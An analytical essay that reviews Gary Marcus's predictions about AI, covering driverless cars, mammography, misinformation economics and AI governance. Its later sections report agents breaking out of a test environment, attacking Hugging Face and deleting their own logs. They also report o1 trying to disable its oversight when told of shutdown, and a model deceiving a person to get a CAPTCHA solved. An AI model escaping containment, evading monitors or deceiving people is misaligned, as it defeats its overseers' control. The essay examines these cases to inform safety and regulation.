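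Marcus was right that driverless-car companies disclosed too little about their remote staff. In *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?*, he asked how much Cruise's cars depended on these staff, and within hours the company's chief executive essentially confirmed that the cars needed regular human help. In *Rethinking "driverless cars"*, Marcus concluded that Level 5 driving, in which a car needs no human help anywhere, was a long way off. He added that Waymo was probably better than Cruise, but that nobody outside the companies knew by how much.

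The prediction about safety has held up less well. Uncanny Valley's *What's Lost When the Human Drivers Are Gone?* describes how, by March 2025, people could pay for a driverless ride in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo has since sought to expand to Illinois, which The 21st Show's *Do self-driving cars have a future in Illinois?* discusses. According to Freakonomics Radio, the journalist Timothy B. Lee found that Waymo's cars had about 80 percent fewer severe crashes than human drivers. Smart Driving Cars' *Waymo crashes examined by Understanding AI's Kai Williams* (2025) covers 45 serious crashes, many of which were other drivers' fault, and discusses how hard it is to compare Waymo's cars fairly with human drivers.

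One listener complained in a review that the 2023 episode never compared the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers. That was a serious omission, because Marcus himself had used human drivers as the standard. He objects that such comparisons test a car plus its remote helpers. That matters for deciding whether the car is autonomous, but a passenger mostly wants to know whether the whole service is safe. Marcus can still say that nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere, but it's much harder to argue that a service without a driver in the car must be more dangerous.

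### Jokes

The humor episode became outdated so quickly that Marcus had to update it before it came out. In Aventine's *Can AI Make You Laugh?*, Saphra argues that a punchline has to surprise people, while developers train language models to be as unsurprising as possible. She had asked ChatGPT for jokes about being a Jewish New Yorker whose girlfriend grew up Mormon in Kentucky. It refused, and when she pressed, it produced a line about matzo that she couldn't understand. But her argument is too broad, because a model trained on many jokes can learn that a setup usually leads to an unexpected ending.

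Mankoff thought AI did fairly well at wordplay, but he said deeper humor depends on understanding people. His example was a cartoon of a wife holding her husband's manuscript and telling him, "I'm not saying this just because you're my husband. It stinks."

Choi's team tested whether GPT-3 could explain jokes. One cartoon, captioned "Can you please pass the cow?", showed executives at a meeting with enormous cups of coffee. GPT-3 correctly explained that such big cups would need a whole cow, then added that the cow was "probably not lactose free." Across the study, people preferred explanations written by humans the vast majority of the time.

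GPT-4 came out while Marcus was making the episode, so he asked Mankoff to try again. In one caption written entirely by AI, a caveman on the subway tells a businessman, "It's not just a club, it's a lifestyle." The caption came 70th out of about 5,000 entries in a contest. Mankoff still thought the models couldn't pick out their best captions, but he expected that training on human ratings could fix this. Marcus ended by saying that AI still can't tell what's funny.

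His conclusion was therefore narrower than his initial doubts, and it concerned models that are now several generations old. Researchers could test it on 2026 models by asking them to rank captions that readers have already voted on and comparing their choices with an experienced editor's.

### Mammograms after Watson

Medicine is a good test of the argument from past failures, because a later and different kind of AI has now had a large trial in cancer care. Gommers and colleagues reported the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). They randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. The radiologists with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 percent for the others, without raising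 more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

AI has helped with cancer despite Watson's failure. A past failure is a guide to a new system only to the extent that the two share whatever caused the failure. Watson had to combine incomplete records and doctors' notes into treatment advice, whereas the mammography system helps with one well-defined question about an image, and later diagnoses show which answers were right.

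The trial largely fits Marcus's more careful advice. He had praised Saria for choosing a manageable problem, keeping doctors involved and testing the system in real hospitals, and the Swedish researchers went further by randomizing. Their result doesn't show that AI can take a patient's whole file and produce a treatment plan, as IBM promised. A company that promises this today would need a trial of that task, and neither Watson's failure nor the success in mammography can replace one.

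## The TED talk: cheap falsehood, unreliable machines and a global agency

Watson's failure in medicine mostly cost IBM and its hospital partners money. In his April 2023 TED talk, Marcus argued that newer AI was still unreliable but could do much wider damage, because companies were releasing it to a hundred million people at once and some of them wanted to use it to produce falsehoods. He asked for an International Agency for AI to deal with the problem.

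### From space aliens to safety cases

According to a summary by the note-taking app TwinMind, Marcus began with people who spread misinformation on purpose. A friend of his had needed about ten minutes to get a chatbot to write a story in which TED conspired with space aliens. Marcus expected others to use chatbots in the same way to influence elections.

He then turned to falsehoods that nobody intended. ChatGPT had made up a sexual harassment scandal about a real professor and cited an invented *Washington Post* article as evidence. Another system had written that Elon Musk died in a car crash in March 2018. In GZERO Media's *Getting to know generative AI with Gary Marcus*, a 2023 podcast interview with Ian Bremmer, Marcus explained how this could happen. Other people had died in Teslas, and Musk is Tesla's chief executive, so the words appear together. The system didn't distinguish running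 Tesla from owning the Tesla that crashed.

Bremmer asked why a chatbot couldn't run a quick search before it answered. Marcus replied that a program would first have to translate its sentences into logical statements and check those against a database, which researchers had been trying to do for 75 years. Companies have since made search a routine step for chatbots, without solving that problem. A model can still misread the page it cites, as Marcus complained Bing did, but a partial fix was easier than he thought.

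Some of his other examples had already happened. A chatbot suggesting careers added fashion when the user said she was a woman, then replaced it with engineering when she said she was a man. An OpenAI model had got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to keep out bots, by claiming to have impaired vision. Marcus also worried that AI could design chemical weapons quickly, and he thought scammers might soon trick millions of people at a time with AutoGPT, software in which one AI system directs another.

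On the technical side, Marcus called for hybrid systems that combine symbolic AI with neural networks, but admitted that he didn't know how to build them. He took the human brain as proof that such systems are possible, since people have both fast intuition and slow, deliberate reasoning.

Marcus didn't expect companies to make AI trustworthy if left alone, because what is good for society may not be good for business. In his book *Taming Silicon Valley*, which Hendrix (2024) discussed with him, he wrote more sharply that AI companies want the public to absorb the damage from misinformation and voice-cloning scams "without them paying a nickel." This argument is stronger for harms to outsiders than for harms to customers. A company loses customers if its chatbot keeps giving them wrong answers, so it has a reason to fix that. It has much less reason to protect the professor, who may never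 have been a customer.

Marcus proposed an international agency for AI, and pointed to the organizations that governments had built around nuclear power. Before releasing a new model, companies would have to present a safety case, an argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its planned use. They would then release the model in phases, much as drug makers run trials. The agency would also do research, since nobody knew how much misinformation there was, how fast it was growing or how much of it came from language models. He ended with a survey in which 91 percent of people agreed that AI should be carefully managed.

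Afterward TED's Chris Anderson asked about misuse. According to a summary on the website Video Highlight, Marcus replied that someone had "jailbroken" even GPT-4 (got around its restrictions) in about five minutes. He added that bad actors could also use models with no restrictions, such as one that had spread after Meta released it. Anderson suggested that human feedback might already be giving the models a kind of symbolic wisdom. Marcus disagreed, because he thought they stored statistics about words instead of relationships between things, which made their guardrails clumsy. For example, GPT gave a long, evasive answer when someone asked about the religion of the first Jewish president.

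### What a million falsehoods cost

Marcus had discussed the cost of misinformation three months earlier, in his interview with Ezra Klein. In the extracts on MindBlog, he says that Russian trolls spent something like a million dollars a month during the 2016 election, and that they could now buy their own version of GPT-3 for less than $500,000 and run it in "limitless quantity." The $500,000 figure was what the company MosaicML quoted for training a model of GPT-3's quality. The comparison is a little loose because the trolls' budget was monthly, while training is a one-time expense that doesn't cover the cost of running the model.

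But a propagandist didn't need to own a model. In January 2023 OpenAI charged $0.02 for 1,000 tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads and writes. For a million posts of 500 tokens each:

1,000,000 × 500 = 500,000,000 tokens

500,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × $0.02 = $10,000

That is one cent per post, so the trolls' monthly budget would have bought 100 million posts. A propagandist would have to produce 50 million posts before a $500,000 model became cheaper than OpenAI's service, even if the model cost nothing to run. The better reason to own a model is that OpenAI, which can close the accounts of propagandists it catches, can't switch off a model running on their own computers.

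Klein cited the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying, which involves knowing the truth and steering away from it, and bullshit, which has no real relationship to the truth. He feared that AI would "drive the cost of bullshit to zero" without lowering the cost of accurate information. The conversation also covered readers, who might catch one fake news story but not 10,000. If every answer looks like a Wikipedia page, they may believe all of it or give up and believe none of it.

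### Why cheap text may not persuade anyone

The main objection to this argument is that writing was never the hard part of propaganda. Roughly:

people persuaded = posts × readers per post × share of readers persuaded

Language models let propagandists write more posts, but people have limited time to read them. If propagandists write a hundred times as much, each post may get close to a hundredth as many readers. To reach more people, they need real followers or a newspaper that picks up the story, neither of which a language model supplies.

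In *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, published in *The Economist* in April 2023, Marcus and Reuel reported that many experts feared a "tsunami of misinformation" that would be an imminent threat to the American presidential election. The 2024 elections were an early test of that fear. Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI* reports that the company disrupted more than 20 attempts to use its models for fake content, some of it about elections in the United States, Rwanda, India and the European Union. But Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in an overview that Casey Newton linked to in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, called AI's part in that year's elections "the apocalypse that wasn't." They also found good uses, such as candidates translating their messages into more languages.

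Later campaigns mostly fit the same pattern. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), bad actors were adding AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts, probably run from China. One tried to stir up anger about data centers and, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* (2026), "achieved basically nothing." In August 2026 OpenAI described a more elaborate Russian operation, with a website of copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia. It too seems to have reached relatively small audiences, although Fortune (2026) noted that the operators still used AI to step up their propaganda.

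Looking credible may matter more than posting in bulk. The Russian operators copied academic work and tried to hide where they were from, which suggests they thought so too. Marcus was right that propagandists would use these tools, but he seems to have overestimated how much quantity matters.

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, so it calls for some caution. The company sees only the operations it catches on its own service, and it has an interest in describing them as failures. Its reports wouldn't normally cover a propagandist who used a model like Meta's.

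The objection is also weaker for fraud, because a scammer doesn't need to change public opinion. At one cent per message, a scam that fools one person in 10,000 costs $100 in text per victim, and it makes money if each victim loses more than that plus the cost of sending the messages. Marcus and Reuel also feared that people would trust everything less. The objection doesn't rule out this loss of trust, which is much harder to measure than votes or clicks.

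### The agency, the Senate and a choice of futures

The fullest definition of the agency is in the *Economist* article, in a passage Marcus quoted soon after the talk in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*. The agency would have "guidance and buy-in" from governments, large technology companies, nonprofits, academia and society at large, and would look for "governance and technical solutions" that promote safe and peaceful AI. The passage describes a place for cooperation and research, and doesn't mention a power to inspect companies or block releases.

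Marcus spent the weeks after TED gathering collaborators and asking philanthropists for money. He was encouraged that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, also wanted leading scientists to work together on controlling AI. Hinton believes neural networks understand the world, and Marcus disagrees. They still wanted much the same thing, which suggests that the case for an agency doesn't depend on which of them is right.

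He was more specific at the Senate hearing on May 16, 2023. In the recordings Aventine used in "The Race to Control AI", Senator John Kennedy asks him for rules in plain English. Marcus proposed a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for medicines, a nimble agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them, and funding for research into AI that can reason about what it is doing. Kennedy called the safety review a good answer, though he wasn't sure he agreed with it. Marcus also got the senators to press Sam Altman of OpenAI about Altman's worst fear, and Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world."

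The comparison with medicines has limits, because a drug trial tests a fixed substance against a particular illness, while people use a chatbot for almost anything and its maker keeps changing it. Marcus's monitoring agency would help with the changes, but it couldn't do much about a model that thousands of people had already downloaded, since nobody can recall all the copies.

Two guests in the episode gave him better reasons for outside review than the fear of misinformation. The author Brian Christian described software that was used on something like a hundred million patients a year to decide who should get extra care. It used the predicted cost of treatment to estimate how sick people were. Black patients had cost an average of $1,800 less than white patients with the same number of conditions, because they had less access to care, so the software ranked them as needing less help even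 though its developers had deliberately left race out. An audit could have found the problem, but Christian said such systems can run for many years before anyone formally audits them. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, replied to technologists who now offered to help, "You broke it. Let us all help fix it." She wanted companies to have to show that their products are safe, as drug makers do.

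Marcus added that every country needs its own AI agency as well as a global one, that independent scientists should take part, and that all AI-generated content should be labeled. Honest companies could follow this rule, but a propagandist running a private model would ignore it.

He ended the talk with two possible futures. In the good one, a global agency might exist by the end of 2023, and by 2029 AI would be helping with medicine, climate change and care for the elderly. In the bad one, a few companies would be more powerful than most governments by 2025, job losses would cause unrest by 2027, and by 2029 misaligned AI in power grids and defense systems could cause deaths.

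### What became of the idea

No global agency appeared in 2023. In *TED, AI, and the test of time*, written as TED's next conference opened in April 2024, Marcus (2024) looked back at the previous year's talks and was pleased with "some genuine progress" on global governance, led by the United Nations and the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe adopted an AI treaty the following month, and the UN General Assembly set up an international scientific panel on AI in 2025. The treaty places duties on the governments that join it, and the panel assesses evidence. Neither reviews companies' models before release, which was the strongest measure in Marcus's plan.

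In the same essay he judged that "realists" like himself had done better than either TED's optimists or Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned that AI would kill everyone. He counted his warning about bad actors as correct because they were increasingly using language models. That is a low standard, since he had also warned of a threat to democracy, and in April 2024 most of that year's elections, including the American one, were still to come.

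### Rogue agents and criminal liability

By 2026 Marcus was talking less about propaganda and more about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When PBS's Brangham and Norris covered the story on August 31, Marcus said that agents were getting more powerful, partly because developers now run them in loops until they get something right. But he mostly blamed OpenAI for not properly sealing off the test environment and not watching what the agents were doing. One agent had written that its attack was "arguably unauthorized," and nothing had flagged the message. He called for standards that evolve with the technology, as in finance, and for criminal liability when a company ignores them and causes harm.

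This is a change from the plan he gave the Senate. The agents broke out during testing, so a review before public release would have come too late. Rules about how companies run their own tests could have helped. Liability also addresses his complaint about incentives more directly than an agency does, because it makes the company pay.

On September 9, Marcus (2026) called for a public boycott in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, arguing that neither the companies nor the government had a serious plan for the risks. He quoted Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Marcus doesn't share that fear, but he argued that people who do and keep building AI are reckless by their own standards. His argument is consistent, but much of the essay's urgency comes from a forecast he rejects. He had taken extinction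 more seriously in "The Race to Control AI", where he said AI could conceivably wipe out humanity by helping someone make bioweapons or by triggering a nuclear attack.

The White House instead backed self-regulation by AI companies. PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026) reported the agreement on September 29, and that evening Marcus told PBS News that self-regulation was "not enough." Six days later, on Fox Business, he added that self-policing leaves infrastructure vulnerable, as Moriarty reported. A lesson plan about the PBS interview, PBS News Hour Classroom's *Should AI companies be allowed to 'self-regulate'?* (2026), has students explain why he finds some warnings about AI misguided and when he thinks the country should set up independent evaluators.

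### Can AI be "not actually that smart" and dangerous?

In a PBS interview, Marcus called the break-in alarming but said the agents were "fundamentally not actually that smart." Casey Newton had attacked this combination of views in a December 2024 Platformer essay, which divided AI's critics into those who think it is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous." Newton conceded that Marcus doesn't quite say AI is fake and sucks, but thought his arguments gave that view academic respectability.

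Newton complained that skeptics keep "staring at the floor" of what AI can do while its developers raise the ceiling. He repeated Scott Alexander's point that newer models solve the problems Marcus used against older ones, and added that chatbots had become much more honest and helpful in two years. The dangers had grown too. Amazon's security chief had seen attempted attacks rise from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months. In tests where OpenAI indicated to its o1 model that it would be shut down, the model tried to disable the system overseeing it 5 percent of the time. Newton thought that people who expect the whole industry to collapse won't prepare for any of this.

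Marcus replied the next day, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, that Newton had set up a false choice. He argued that a stupid AI that is blind to facts is still useful for propaganda, and that one that hallucinates could end up choosing targets for a weapon. He denied believing that language models would disappear or that AGI would never come. He wrote that he would bet a lot that progress from bigger language models was slowing, but "I wouldn't bet the entire species on it." He considered even a 5 percent chance that he was wrong reason enough to start on a global treaty, since treaties tend to take a decade.

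Marcus is right that a system doesn't need great intelligence to cause harm. The made-up scandal about the professor took only a fluent program and a large audience. Harm depends on what a system can do, how many people and machines it can reach, and whether anyone is monitoring it. Poor understanding can increase the harm, because a system that doesn't understand an instruction can't be relied on to follow it.

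The Hugging Face break-in fits his account less well because it took considerable skill. According to Brangham and Norris, hundreds of agents made a coordinated attack, and some had tried to delete records of what they did. The message Marcus read out on PBS is also a problem for him. He said that one can't just tell agents not to steal credentials and expect them to understand, yet the agent that wrote the message had correctly described what it was doing as probably unauthorized and went ahead anyway. He could answer that writing the right word isn't comprehension. But if an agent can recognize a rule and still break it, better understanding won't be enough to make it safe.

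His practical advice holds either way. A simple program that searched the agents' messages for the word "unauthorized" could have alerted someone at OpenAI. Newton's criticism matters more for later safeguards, because a company that thinks its agents aren't very smart may build a test environment or monitor that more capable agents can get around.
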